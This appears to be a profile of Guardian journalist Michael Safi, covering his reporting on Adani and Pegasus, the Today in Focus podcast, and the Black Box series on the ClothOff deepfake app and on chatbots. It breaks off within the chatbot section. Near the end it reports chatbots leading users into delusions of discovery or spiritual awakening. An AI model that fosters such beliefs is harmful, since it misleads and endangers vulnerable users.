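# Michael Safi: from Guardian foreign correspondent to presenter of podcasts about AI

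## Reporting from Sydney, Delhi and Beirut

Michael Safi is a journalist at The Guardian, a British newspaper. He worked there as a reporter and foreign correspondent before becoming a lead presenter of its daily news podcast, Today in Focus, in 2021. Readers interested in artificial intelligence are more likely to know him from Black Box, a 2024 podcast series he reported and hosted about people whose lives AI had changed, and from its September 2026 successor, Black Box: The Chatbots. Until 2021 he wrote mostly about elections, disasters, militants and corporate money, and technology was one interest among several.

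Safi was a reporter for Guardian Australia in Sydney, then South Asia correspondent in Delhi, then international correspondent in Beirut, according to *Michael Safi and Nosheen Iqbal announced as new presenters*, a Guardian press release that the podcasting newsletter Podnews ran in July 2021. The release gives no dates for these postings and no details of his training, so the chronology before 2021 is approximate.

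### Sydney and Delhi

Safi's job in Sydney is the least documented part of his career. His exact starting date at Guardian Australia, the paper's online Australian edition, is not public, but it cannot be earlier than May 2013, when the edition opened. He had left by about 2016. According to *Michael Safi*, a 2019 profile from the Australia India Youth Dialogue (AIYD), a forum for young leaders from the two countries, he had by then spent three years covering India, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Bangladesh and the Maldives from Delhi.

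A correspondent with a region like that covers several countries alone, following the local press, keeping up contacts in each capital, travelling when something large happens, and explaining the news to readers who may know nothing of the background. Safi's region held more than one and a half billion people. In the spring of 2019, two of its biggest stories overlapped. India held a general election in seven rounds from 11 April to 19 May. On 21 April, Easter Sunday, Islamist suicide bombers attacked churches and hotels in Sri Lanka and killed more than 250 people. The Guardian's press release lists both among the stories he covered, along with the July 2018 rescue of twelve boys and their football coach from a flooded cave in Thailand. Thailand was outside his region, but newspapers tend to send whoever is nearest.

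Between the large events, Safi wrote smaller pieces, a few of which Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, republished. One was about Kanakadurga, whose family allegedly beat her and threw her out because she had entered Sabarimala, a Hindu shrine in Kerala that had long kept out women of childbearing age. Another was about a charity in Uttar Pradesh that had paid for five ambulances for cows, at a time when zeal for protecting the animals was also leading to more violence. A third was about the two members of India's parliament who did not have to stand for election because the country still reserved their seats for Anglo-Indians.

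The AIYD profile lists technology among his subjects, alongside the changing position of Indian women, caste discrimination, the environment, politics and the economy. The technology story among the Gulf News pieces is slight and has little to do with machine learning. It is about an Indian app meant to fight pornography addiction, whose developer planned to include prayers so that people of every religion could use it.

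AIYD credits him with breaking two weightier stories. The first was the emergence of an al-Qaeda cell in Kashmir, the Himalayan region that India and Pakistan both claim. This was presumably Ansar Ghazwat-ul-Hind. An al-Qaeda-linked outlet announced the group's creation in July 2017 and named as its head Zakir Musa, a former commander of an established Kashmiri militant group. Kashmir's militants had mostly fought for independence or for union with Pakistan, whereas this group saw itself as part of a global jihad. It stayed small, and Indian forces killed Musa in May 2019. The second story, about the Adani Group, is much better documented.

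### The Adani customs file

In 2017 the Adani Group, one of India's largest conglomerates, was trying to build the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland. Environmental campaigners were fighting the mine in the courts, partly because it would be close to the Great Barrier Reef. On 15 August that year the Guardian published Safi's report on a file from the Directorate of Revenue Intelligence (DRI), India's customs investigators. The file was 97 pages long, according to Scroll, an Indian news site that summarised the story. It is not publicly known how the Guardian obtained the file.

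The DRI alleged that the group had inflated the price of equipment for an electricity project in Maharashtra to move money abroad. Menon (2017) described the alleged scheme in *Adani, the man no one wants to write against*, an article for the media-criticism site Newslaundry. PMC Projects handled the purchasing and subcontracted it to a Dubai firm, Electrogen Infra. Electrogen bought a consignment from Hyundai Heavy Industries in South Korea for 65 million US dollars and sold it to PMC for 260 million. The investigators traced the money to a Mauritius company that they alleged was controlled by Vinod Adani, the elder brother of the group's founder, Gautam Adani. They put the total at about 15 billion rupees, very roughly 235 million dollars at the time. Scroll reported that part of it allegedly came from loans by two Indian banks, neither of which the DRI accused of breaking the law.

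Much of this was already in print. As Menon pointed out, the Economic Times, an Indian business daily, had reported in January 2014 that the DRI had opened a case, and had given an even higher figure. Safi, who had worked in both India and Australia, added the documentary evidence and a reason for people in Australia to care about the case. Adani was waiting for a decision on about US$700 million of public money from the Northern Australia Infrastructure Facility, a government lender, and Vinod Adani was a director of four companies that proposed to build a railway and expand a coal port for the mine. The Guardian said it was publishing excerpts so that the lender and the public could judge whether Adani was a suitable recipient.

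In the report, Adani "strongly denied the allegations of overvaluation" and said its transactions followed the rules and it was cooperating with the investigators. The article also made clear that Hyundai had not known of any illegality.

The story received little coverage in India. Menon went through the print editions in Delhi and Mumbai and found that the business dailies, including the Economic Times, had ignored it. Only a few digital outlets, such as Scroll, The Wire and The Quint, had picked it up. Menon then wrote to the major news organisations to ask why, and whether it had anything to do with a legal notice that an Adani company had sent to Paranjoy Guha Thakurta, then editor of the journal Economic and Political Weekly. Fear of legal action is a plausible explanation, but editors may also have seen the story as a three-year-old case with new paperwork.

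None of it was proof against the company. Later in 2017 the DRI's adjudicating officer dropped over-valuation proceedings against Adani companies. Queensland's government vetoed the Australian loan that December, after an election campaign in which the mine had been a recurring issue.

### Beirut

Safi moved to the Middle East between the 2019 profile and the 2021 press release, with a broader title than he had held in Delhi. The largest story of his Beirut posting was the explosion at the city's port on 4 August 2020. A fire set off 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate that had sat there for six years without adequate safeguards. The explosion killed at least 218 people, injured more than 7,000 and drove about 300,000 from their homes.

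He covered the explosion, and the Guardian says he also took a leading role in its worldwide coverage of the coronavirus. It said so in an announcement meant to promote him, so "leading" may be slightly exaggerated. The pandemic differed from an election or a bombing because it wasn't confined to one place, and a reporter could do much of the work from a desk in Lebanon. The investigation he joined in 2021 was also a different kind of assignment, and it took him back to India, though he no longer lived there.

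### The Pegasus Project

Pegasus is spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Its operator can take control of a target's smartphone, read encrypted messages and switch on the microphone and camera. NSO says it sells only to vetted governments. In the Pegasus Project, more than 80 journalists from 17 news organisations investigated how those governments used it. Of Safi's investigations, this one has the best-documented working method. The steps below come from a mid-2021 account of the Indian side of the work by Siddharth Varadarajan, founding editor of The Wire, the project's Indian partner. He names Safi among a handful of outside reporters who worked on "crucial elements" of it but doesn't specify which, so the steps describe the team's work rather than Safi's alone.

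It began when Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit that coordinates investigations across newsrooms, and Amnesty International gained access to a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories explained that NSO's clients had selected these numbers for surveillance. This did not mean that every phone had been hacked. More than 1,000 of the numbers were Indian, according to Global Voices, an international network of writers.

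In March 2021 a reporter whom Varadarajan trusted called him and asked whether he had an iPhone. She flew to Delhi, had him leave his phones in another room, and connected him by secure video to two editors at Forbidden Stories. Tests detected Pegasus on a phone he had used until the previous year. The Wire joined the project, and its reporters worked with Joanna Slater and Niha Masih of The Washington Post, Julien Bouissou of Le Monde, and Safi. Bouissou and Safi had previously been posted in India.

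The list contained numbers without names, so the reporters first had to find out who owned them. They tried apps that match callers to names, which helped but could also mislead, then WhatsApp profiles and internet searches. They also searched their own phone directories and those of well-connected acquaintances, and a former Delhi correspondent was presumably useful here. They confirmed one number, belonging to the secretary of a former chief minister of Karnataka, only when a reporter found it in Kannada-language PDFs on the state assembly's website. They rang numbers and asked only as a last resort, because a stranger on the list might immediately tell the government. By the deadline of 18 July they had verified more than 300 Indian numbers, a little under a third of the total.

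The reporters then needed evidence from the phones. Every person they approached raised the risk of a leak, so they approached only 40 to 50, and Amnesty's laboratory examined about 22 handsets. Seven had traces of an infection and three more had signs of an attempt. Varadarajan calls this a 50 per cent strike rate, but it cannot be applied to the rest of the list, because the reporters had chosen whom to ask and many targets had since replaced their phones. A clean result from an Android phone also means little, because Android devices do not keep the detailed logs that Amnesty's tools rely on.

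The most important test took place six days before publication. In a hotel lobby, Varadarajan met Prashant Kishor, an election strategist who had advised a leading opponent of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in West Bengal. He drove Kishor straight to Slater's home, where she uploaded a copy of Kishor's phone to Amnesty's server. Two hours later the result was positive, with traces from April 2021, during West Bengal's election.

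Several kinds of evidence supported the team's findings. Across the world, 37 phones had traces of Pegasus, and in many cases the times of those traces matched the times recorded beside the same numbers in the leak. WhatsApp had warned some people on the list in 2019 that they had been targeted with Pegasus. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group outside the project, reviewed Amnesty's forensic analysis and reached the same results.

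The reporters put their findings to NSO and the governments concerned only at the end of their investigation. NSO and the Indian government denied that the list was authentic. Amit Shah, India's home minister, said that the consortium had timed its stories to disrupt the opening of parliament on 19 July. Varadarajan replied that the government had fixed that date only at the end of June, after the partners had agreed on their deadline.

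The evidence was weakest on who had used Pegasus, because forensic tests can detect the spyware on a phone but do not identify the customer. Varadarajan infers that an Indian agency was responsible because NSO says it sells only to governments, no foreign state would plausibly care about such an odd mixture of Indian journalists, ministers, activists and a former Supreme Court employee, and the selections began in mid-2017, around the time of Modi's visit to Israel. His argument is strong but circumstantial. For some of the best-known people on the list, there is no proof even of hacking. The list included numbers belonging to Rahul Gandhi, the opposition leader, and, according to Forbidden Stories' *Pegasus Project*, at least five of his friends, but nobody examined those phones.

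In *Zero-click spyware* (2022), the Committee to Protect Journalists counted at least 40 journalists among the 174 Indians whom the project had named as potential targets, six of them connected with The Wire. A committee appointed by India's Supreme Court later examined 29 phones and in 2022 reported malware on five, though it could not establish that the malware was Pegasus. The targeting seems to have continued. For *India* (2023), an investigation with The Washington Post, Amnesty International's laboratory examined Indian journalists' iPhones and confirmed new Pegasus attacks, the latest in October 2023. Varadarajan was again among the targets.

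By then Safi had changed jobs. The first Pegasus stories appeared on 18 July 2021. Two days later, according to the date on Podnews' *Today in Focus* page, the Guardian announced that he would be one of the podcast's new presenters, working from Beirut.

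## Presenting Today in Focus

Safi joined Today in Focus more than two and a half years after the Guardian launched it in November 2018. The New York Times had started The Daily, which set the pattern for newspaper podcasts, nearly two years before that launch. The Financial Times launched a daily podcast a month before the Guardian did, and The Economist followed two months after the Guardian.

An episode usually covers one story in about half an hour. The presenter interviews a guest, often a Guardian journalist who has reported on the story. Producers add music, recordings from the scene and the voices of people involved. By the end of 2023, a team of 14, including the two lead presenters, made the podcast.

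Tobitt (2023) interviewed Safi and Nicole Jackson, the programme's first executive producer and by then the Guardian's head of audio, for *What The Guardian has learned from five years of daily news podcasting*, an article in the trade publication Press Gazette. Jackson said the team had decided early on against a round-table discussion. They also wanted the programme to be international, because few rivals were and the Guardian already had reporters around the world. The first episode was about the election of the far-right politician Jair Bolsonaro as president of Brazil. It used a lot of tape that the Guardian journalist Tom Phillips had recorded there, and Jackson still thought it a good example of what the programme was for.

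The format is fairly loose. Safi told Tobitt that an episode might be a short documentary, an interview with the paper's political editor straight after a Downing Street briefing, or a conversation with a Ukrainian volunteer in the first week of the war or with a journalist in Gaza during the bombing.

### Replacing Anushka Asthana

Anushka Asthana, a former joint political editor of the Guardian, had presented Today in Focus from the start. When she left the paper in July 2021, the Guardian replaced her with Safi, who came from foreign news, and Nosheen Iqbal, a reporter at The Observer, then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. Iqbal had worked mostly in features and the arts, with a spell as a radio and podcast critic. The two were to start within weeks and present separate episodes. Rachel Humphreys, who already presented some episodes, would continue.

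Safi was to stay in Beirut, which the Guardian said would strengthen the programme's international coverage. In the press release on Podnews, he praised Asthana and the team for giving the podcast a sound that was "smart, authoritative and fun - not bad for a 200-year old" (the Guardian was founded in 1821). He said he wanted to keep finding new ways to share the two papers' journalism. His interview with Tobitt, after more than two years in the job, is much more informative than these standard press-release remarks.

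Safi had planned to keep reporting while he presented, but he soon found how much time a daily programme took, even with a co-presenter. He said an episode might sound like someone asking questions for half an hour, but the work behind it would astonish anyone who hadn't seen it.

### What changed from reporting

Safi still pursued some of his own stories. He presented the programme's series on the Pegasus investigation, presumably one of his first jobs for the podcast. Jackson said the Guardian's investigations team had brought in the audio staff early so that they could record material for the series. Early access matters more for a podcast than for a newspaper article, because a writer can reconstruct a meeting from notes, while a producer who wasn't recording has only people's recollections of it.

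Jackson picked out Safi's 2022 episode about a spate of bank robberies in Beirut. Safi begins it by saying, "A couple of weeks ago, I went to meet a bank robber." Many of the robbers that year were customers trying to get at their own savings. Lebanon's banks had restricted withdrawals since late 2019, while the currency lost more than 90 per cent of its value. In the best-known case, in September 2022, Sali Hafez held up a branch with a toy pistol and left with about 13,000 dollars from her family's account. She said the money was for her sister's cancer treatment.

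The episode used the robberies to explain the state of the Lebanese economy. Jackson called the opening "a really clever device" because it introduced the subject through a person instead of policy or economics. By then the team was building its introductions as miniature stories. There were many more news podcasts than in 2018, and she thought a programme had to work hard to win people over in the first minute.

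A newspaper feature could have started with the same robber, but it would probably have left out Safi, and readers wouldn't have heard anyone speak. He told Tobitt that much of the best material a reporter gathers never reaches the page, such as how a place looks and smells, or what you can learn about someone's life from their voice. He thought narrative podcasts were unusually good at putting listeners in another person's place, and that few other kinds of news podcast came close. He was promoting his own programme, but he also knew from years of writing for a newspaper what kind of material it left out.

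The presenter also needs a different attitude to the subject from a correspondent, who is supposed to know more than the reader. Safi said the team assumed no knowledge, and summed up the presenter's message to the listener as "I know as much as you about this". Presenter and listener would then find someone who understood the subject and work it out step by step, as if talking to a friend in the pub. Safi thought people needed this because they were getting more news than ever and ending up more confused.

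Safi must have been partly pretending not to know the answers on some stories. He had helped to report the Pegasus investigation and had been based in Beirut during the banking crisis, so he knew far more about both than most listeners. On such stories, a presenter has to ask questions he could answer himself. This helps anyone explaining a complicated subject, because it keeps them from skipping steps that a newcomer needs.

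The format is better suited to explaining the Guardian's journalism than to testing it, because a presenter interviewing a colleague about the colleague's own reporting has little reason to challenge it. Jackson described the podcast as a way into Guardian stories that looked complicated or intimidating, which people could then go back and read.

Safi also had to meet a daily deadline. A newspaper can hold back a story that isn't ready and print something else, but a daily podcast has one main story and, as Safi put it, "something has to come out the next day." The team therefore planned for interviews to go wrong and always had a fallback. Jackson had learned to do this from the early days, when less thorough plans and late Brexit votes in parliament regularly kept them working until midnight or as late as two in the morning. Safi said it was "nothing short of miraculous" that they had put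 out an episode every weekday for five years.

### Audience and awards

The programme was already growing quickly when Safi arrived. Its listens rose by 51 per cent between 2019 and 2020, and by July 2021 it had released more than 600 episodes. In November 2023 it passed 250 million total listens. Five years of weekday episodes is roughly 1,300, which gives an average of about 190,000 listens per episode, though one person can account for many listens.

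In December 2023, Tobitt reported Guardian figures showing that 76 per cent of the audience had been listening for at least a year and 35 per cent for more than three years. Those who had listened for more than three years must have started under Asthana, so about a third of the audience had stayed through the change of presenters. The figures don't include how many listeners left. Women made up 52 per cent of listeners, and the share aged 25 to 34 was higher than average.

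The main award Today in Focus won during Safi's time was gold for news and current affairs at the British Podcast Awards (RadioToday, *British Podcast Awards winners announced in London*). The ceremony was on 28 September 2023, according to *Podcast Gold* (2023), City, University of London's notice for an event with some of the winners. The silver went to a BBC series about Shamima Begum, who left London as a schoolgirl to join Islamic State. The award honours the whole team rather than Safi individually.

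### An episode on OpenAI

Today in Focus covered artificial intelligence before Safi made a series about it. The Guardian's *He's back* (2023), a half-hour episode released on 24 November, was about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The board had sacked Altman a week earlier, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and he was reinstated within days. The episode also covered what this meant for the future of AI, with Blake Montgomery, a Guardian technology journalist, as the guest.

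The episode's summary doesn't name the presenter, who could have been Safi or one of his colleagues, so the episode isn't evidence that he covered AI before 2024. It does give an idea of how the daily programme handled the subject, with a journalist explaining that week's news in thirty minutes.

### Leaving the programme

Safi stopped being a regular presenter between March 2025, when listings still named him, and early October. On 3 October, *Guardian announces seven new hires in audio and video journalism* (Ponsford, 2025) reported that Annie Kelly, who already worked at the Guardian, was joining Helen Pidd and Iqbal as a presenter. The article doesn't mention Safi.

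Safi had probably left before Kelly arrived, because an undated listing on GetPodcast names only Iqbal and Pidd. But listings are rough evidence, because one on Apple Podcasts names Safi and Pidd but omits Iqbal, who was a presenter both in 2023 and in October 2025. Ponsford's report is better evidence because it describes who was presenting the programme on a known date.

Neither Safi nor the Guardian appears to have given a reason for his departure, and it would be a guess to connect it with changes at the paper. The Guardian was putting more money into audio and video at the time, and the programme later gained a ten-minute evening edition, The Latest, which is also on YouTube. Safi had also done another kind of audio work by then, reporting and hosting Black Box in 2024 while still a presenter of the daily programme.

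## Black Box and the search for the makers of ClothOff

Today in Focus released a new episode every weekday, whereas Safi and his colleagues had six months to work on a single story for Black Box. Black Box is a narrative podcast, a scripted series built from scenes and characters the team reported. The Guardian's previous narrative podcast, Can I Tell You a Secret?, was about a cyberstalker and led to a Netflix documentary.

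Safi reported and hosted the series, Alex Atack produced it and Joshua Kelly was executive producer, according to *Guardian launches new podcast series*, the trade site InPublishing's version of the launch announcement. Nicola Alexandrou helped with production, Rudi Zygadlo did the music and sound design, and Nicole Jackson commissioned the series. The prologue came out on 29 February 2024, according to Podcasting Today's *The Guardian launches podcast exploring collision between AI and us*. Six episodes followed on Mondays and Thursdays from 4 March, so the last would have come out on 21 March.

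Safi said in the announcement that they had set out to explore the effects intelligent machines were already having. While reporting, they were "drawn to the people whose lives were becoming intertwined with AI", and they decided that the series was about what it means to be human when machines can comfort people, cure diseases and fight wars. Although the statement was promotional, the finished series fits it. Nearly every episode focuses on one or two people and introduces the technology through their experiences.

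### The episodes

The prologue is about Hannah (not her real name), a socially isolated woman, and Noah, her AI companion. An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. Noah has changed her life for the better, but she has concerns about him.

"The connectionists" is about Geoffrey Hinton, who set out to understand the brain and helped develop neural networks, the systems behind modern AI. In 2023 he warned that these systems could one day take over. The second episode follows the hunt for ClothOff, an app that makes fake nude images. "Repocalypse now" is about Eugenia Kuyda, whose companion app, Replika, reached millions of people and then faced a backlash. The publicity also mentioned a young woman in Norway whose boyfriend forgot who she was overnight. She presumably belongs in this episode, because Replika changed how its chatbots behaved in early 2023 and many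 users complained that their companions had become strangers.

"Bing and I" is the most hopeful episode. Lee Johnson, from Montana, turned to Microsoft's Bing chatbot after doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. According to *Guardian shows how AI already reshapes private lives*, a Newstex blog post about the series, the couple were Buddhists and wanted to know how she could ensure her rebirth. The episode also features Regina Barzilay, a professor in Massachusetts who built a system to detect cancer years before a human could.

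In "The white mask", Detroit police arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shop theft he did not commit, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to the thief. The last episode, "Shut it down?", is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning that AI could be catastrophic for humanity.

### Almendralejo and New Jersey

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI. ClothOff's users upload a photograph of a clothed person, and the software keeps the face and generates a naked body. People who see the picture may have no way of telling that the body isn't the victim's.

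The app became widely known in September 2023 because of Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain. Fake nudes of more than 20 girls there, some as young as 11, circulated in WhatsApp groups, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated nude images of Spanish children spark legal debate over child pornography*. The makers of the images had reportedly used ClothOff. Some of the girls received demands for money to stop the images from spreading further. Marian Rosado, a journalist, found the story through an Instagram live broadcast one Sunday. *The Almendralejo case*, a Euronews podcast episode (Rodriguez Martinez and Rosado, 2023), called the town one of the first global examples of this kind of harassment.

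Spanish police could investigate the schoolchildren who had shared the pictures. In 2024 a youth court gave 15 of them a year's probation. Finding the people who had built and sold the app was much harder. A similar case, also linked to ClothOff, came to light at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in the autumn of 2023.

### The trail to Belarus and Russia

Safi had been searching for the makers of ClothOff for six months when the episode came out on 7 March 2024, so his team must have started at about the time of the Spanish case. The Guardian published a written report on 29 February.

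ClothOff's operators had tried to stay anonymous, even inventing a chief executive. An AI blog had published an interview with him. The blog's owner told Bellingcat, a group that investigates mainly through public records and online traces, that ClothOff had supplied the photograph and that the blog's staff had asked their questions by email. The photograph appeared to be AI-generated.

As in the Adani story, the reporters traced payments. Money paid to ClothOff led them to a company registered in London that claimed to sell products for architecture and industrial design. The company appeared to be a front. Someone had copied its website text and staff list from a genuine business, and one supposed employee told the Guardian he had never heard of the company.

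ClothOff directed job applicants to an email address at another website, which was almost identical to ClothOff's and accepted the same username and password. The registration of that site was supposed to be private, but the reporters traced it to a man in Belarus. They also saw screenshots suggesting that a woman they identified as his sister had done business for ClothOff. An online marketplace for Russian video gamers linked ClothOff to Russia. The marketplace had briefly listed the same London company as ClothOff, and someone whose online profile described him as a developer at the marketplace had uploaded the code of ClothOff's website to GitHub, where programmers share software.

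When the Guardian telephoned the man in Belarus, he denied any connection with the app, and also denied having a sister by that name.

The login is probably the best of this evidence, since two unrelated businesses would be unlikely to share a database of users. It connects the two websites but doesn't connect any particular person to either. People can register a website in someone else's name, and the operators of these apps did use other people's names. ClothOff's main site listed an Estonian company as the owner, but the company's proprietor later told Bellingcat that ClothOff had used the name without permission and that he had helped the Guardian identify the people behind the app. The Guardian's findings about individuals are therefore best read as allegations of links to ClothOff, and they don't establish who owned it or who kept the profits.

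ClothOff answered the Guardian's questions in voice notes, with the speaker's voice disguised. According to Newstex, the speaker claimed that the app was meant to make people less embarrassed about nudity, and that blaming its makers would be like blaming Gmail, which people can use to write to their grandmothers or to run a phishing scam. The comparison is weak because almost everything people do with Gmail is harmless, whereas ClothOff's slogan invited customers to "undress girls for free".

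The Guardian also ran the episode on its daily programme, Today in Focus, on 11 March. According to the episode's description, Safi's search had left him with the bigger question of whether AI would make it impossible to separate fact from fiction. The invented chief executive was a small example of the problem, since the blog that interviewed him had treated ClothOff as a credible company.

### Other investigations

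Bellingcat had been investigating ClothOff separately and published *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) six days before the Guardian's written report. The article focused on how the app took payments when most mainstream payment companies ban such services.

The most elaborate payment method went through G2A, a large marketplace for video games. ClothOff employed "dealers" who were available in chats day and night. A dealer told the customer to buy a particular game key from a particular seller on G2A, and after the sale the customer received ClothOff credits. To G2A and the card company, it looked like someone buying a game. Another dealer sent customers to what appeared to be the website of a computer repair business, where they paid through PayPal. Bellingcat found more than a dozen such payment routes, and the operators switched between them.

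Its researchers also concluded that ClothOff belonged to a loose network with three similar services, Undress, Nudify and DrawNudes. The sites had near-identical designs and payment pages, some of their addresses redirected to one another, and one dedicated server hosted 35 related domains. After Bellingcat contacted them, G2A suspended the sellers and said it would report them to the authorities, and Patreon, a subscription service, closed an account. The investigation named several people whose companies appeared on the sites or had handled payments, and none replied before publication.

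Both investigations relied on what outsiders could see, but in 2025 the German magazine Der Spiegel had help from a whistleblower, a former ClothOff employee with access to internal information. This person put the app's annual budget at around $3.5 million, according to *Nudify app’s plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*, an English-language account of the magazine's findings. Der Spiegel also found evidence that ClothOff had bought at least ten other "nudify" services, and described a plan to attract German customers with fake nudes of well-known singers, actresses and influencers. If that is right, the operators were expanding more than a year after Safi's team and Bellingcat had exposed them.

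### The lawsuits

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of a group of nudify websites, including ClothOff, in August 2024. The whistleblower told Der Spiegel that ClothOff's operators seemed "unimpressed". Suing people who hide behind foreign companies is slow, and the city has since pressured businesses that are easier to find. In July 2026 it sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 nudify apps in their stores (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, Engadget).

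A second lawsuit followed in October 2025, when a girl and her parents sued in federal court in New Jersey. They accuse ClothOff of offering to make nearly anyone nude without safeguards against images of children, according to *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into ‘Hyperrealistic’ Porn* (Mealey's, 2025). The girl, 17 when she sued, was 14 when a male classmate allegedly ran one of her social media photos through the app, according to Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*. The radio station New Jersey 101.5 reported that she is from Union County. Westfield is in the same county, so this may well be the 2023 school case.

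The defendant is AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. A Yale Law School professor, his students and a Florida trial lawyer, Shane Vogt, represent the girl. They also named the messaging service Telegram as a nominal defendant because it had hosted bots that gave people access to the app, India Weekly reported. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the complaint alleges that several other nudify sites send their pictures to ClothOff's software for processing. If that is true, a court order against the company could disable several apps.

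ClothOff told Fox News that it was "technically impossible" to make sexual images of children with its service. This claim is hard to reconcile with the reports from Almendralejo.

TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight*, published some time after the lawsuit was filed, reported that the lawyers were having trouble finding the defendants, the same problem that had occupied Safi for six months. The two main app stores had removed ClothOff and most social platforms had banned it, but it was still available on the web and through a Telegram bot. No ruling on the girl's claims appears to have been reported since, so they remain allegations.

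ClothOff may have lost some of its audience. The Guardian put its traffic at more than four million visits a month in early 2024, and Indicator counted 1.98 million visits to its main domain in October 2025. But the figures may not be comparable, and the drop could also mean customers moved to the other services ClothOff had allegedly bought.

### Do AI's creators know what it is thinking?

In engineering, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. The series *Black Box* takes its title from this idea, and its Hinton episode treats the human brain as a second black box. The Guardian made the strongest claim in its publicity for the series, describing the technology as "so complex that its own creators have no idea what it is thinking".

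This was an exaggeration in 2024 and is more of one now. Developers can inspect every number inside a neural network, but there are billions of them, and nobody chose what each one should do, because training set them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent, with some success. In May 2024, two months after the series came out, the AI company Anthropic described millions of features (patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts) inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that such tools were forming the basis of monitors the company has in live use.

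Lindsey's update also supports a weaker version of the claim. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from that goal to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. The team said the translation tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So the creators have some idea of what their models are "thinking", though they cannot be sure they have read it correctly. The more limited claim in the description of the Hinton episode, that the inventors "don't truly understand how it works", has held up well.

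Safi opens by telling listeners that "we're the last generation who's going to remember life before machines could learn". Taken literally, this is wrong by decades, because Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play draughts in the 1950s. Safi presumably meant the time before machine learning became part of everyday life, which is a reasonable thing to say about 2024.

### Striking cases and common ones

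A series made of remarkable stories can mislead listeners about how common such experiences are. The team chose Hannah, Johnson and Williams because their stories were worth telling, but listeners can't tell from three stories, whether hopeful or frightening, how many users an AI companion helps, how often a chatbot comforts the dying, or how many face-recognition matches end in a wrongful arrest.

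Safi's answer is in the launch announcement, where he called the series "a snapshot of the first moments when everything started to change". A snapshot can show that something happened without showing how common it was. That is enough for some of the episodes. Williams's arrest alone showed that police could jail an innocent man based on a software match, and the search for ClothOff's makers did not depend on how many victims there were.

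It works less well for the series' larger claims. In the same announcement, Jackson said the stories illustrated how AI was "going to change everything", but seven stories are weak evidence for such a forecast. They also don't show how widespread the harm is.

Graphika, a research company whose work Bellingcat cites, found that links to sites making non-consensual deepfake pornography rose by 2,408 per cent on Reddit and X in 2023. Indicator later studied 85 nudify sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while 53 let customers sign in through Google. These figures show that Almendralejo was not an isolated case and that the business depends on some very large companies. They don't measure the number of victims, because one visitor may make no pictures or hundreds, and many girls will never find out that a picture exists.

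### Reception

Critics mostly liked the series. The recommendation site Podcast Rex called it essential. Fiona McCann's Irish Times review, *Black Box* (2024), credited Safi with the research and storytelling skills to go beyond "doomsday prophesying". After five episodes, she thought the villains might be the people who misuse the machines, cut corners with them or let them excuse human failures. That describes the ClothOff story well but fits the Hinton and Yudkowsky episodes less well, because both men worry about what AI might do without a human villain.

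Church Times' *Podcast review* (2025) focused more on "Bing and I". The reviewer, whose church office involves giving guidance and companionship, noted that a chatbot is available at all hours and can simulate endless patience, and wondered whether AI had become "a pop-up priest".

In an Apple Podcasts review titled *Room for improvement*, EndGeneralConsignSet (2024) complained that the first episode made too little use of a solid interview with Hinton. The reviewer wanted more new information about the subject, presented more straightforwardly. This is a fair objection to narrative podcasts in general, since scenes and atmosphere leave less time for explanation.

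Apple chose Black Box as one of its Apple Podcasts Favourites of 2024. The series is also in The Guardian's *The 20 Best Podcasts of 2024* (2024), though this counts for less because the podcast is the newspaper's own. At the 2025 ARIAS, the British radio and audio awards, it was nominated for Best Factual Single Episode but did not win gold, silver or bronze. Audio Academy's *ARIAS 2025 Winners* (2025) lists only the name of the series, so it isn't clear which episode the judges considered. The gold went to Our Whole Life is a Secret and the silver to Degraded by Deepfakes, both on BBC Radio 4.

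## Black Box: The Chatbots

The Guardian released all six episodes of its second AI series on 3 September 2026, on its podcast feed The Guardian Investigates. Together they last about four and a half hours. Safi, by then a former host of Today in Focus, again reported and presented the series. It is only about chatbots and the people who talk to them, whereas the 2024 series covered subjects from fake nudes to cancer detection.

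Safi said in the launch announcement that he had started by investigating why chatbots led some people down "strange rabbit holes", then decided "this was a much bigger story". He made two claims, reported in InPublishing's *The Guardian confirms new season of Black Box*, without naming a source for either. The first was that chatbots had, by one measure, become the biggest provider of mental health advice in the US. The second was that two-thirds of young people in a British survey said they took emotional problems to a chatbot before a person. The American claim resembles a conclusion researchers drew in 2025 from a survey of 499 adults who all had a mental health condition and already used chatbots, a narrow group to generalise from.

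He also called the change a "massive social shift" that he felt was "so far unexplored". This slightly overstates the novelty of his series, since other journalists had already reported the stories behind at least two of the episodes. On the evening of the release, he discussed the series with Ian Sample, the Guardian's science editor, at the London Podcast Festival. Kings Place's publicity for the event, *The Guardian Science Weekly x Black Box*, described digital delusions as the extreme edge of a wider change in how people think.

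### Discoveries made with a chatbot

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a formal diagnosis, for delusions that develop or deepen during long use of a chatbot. In the first episode, "Spirals", Safi travels to the US to meet two people who had been through something like this. According to The Guardian's (2026) episode descriptions, hundreds of people around the world have come to believe they made extraordinary scientific discoveries with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others believe their chatbot has "awakened" or is guiding them to a higher spiritual realm.

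Some clinicians dislike the label, as TechRadar's *Do you have ‘AI psychosis’?* explains. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations or disordered thinking as well as delusions, but most reported cases seem to involve delusions alone.

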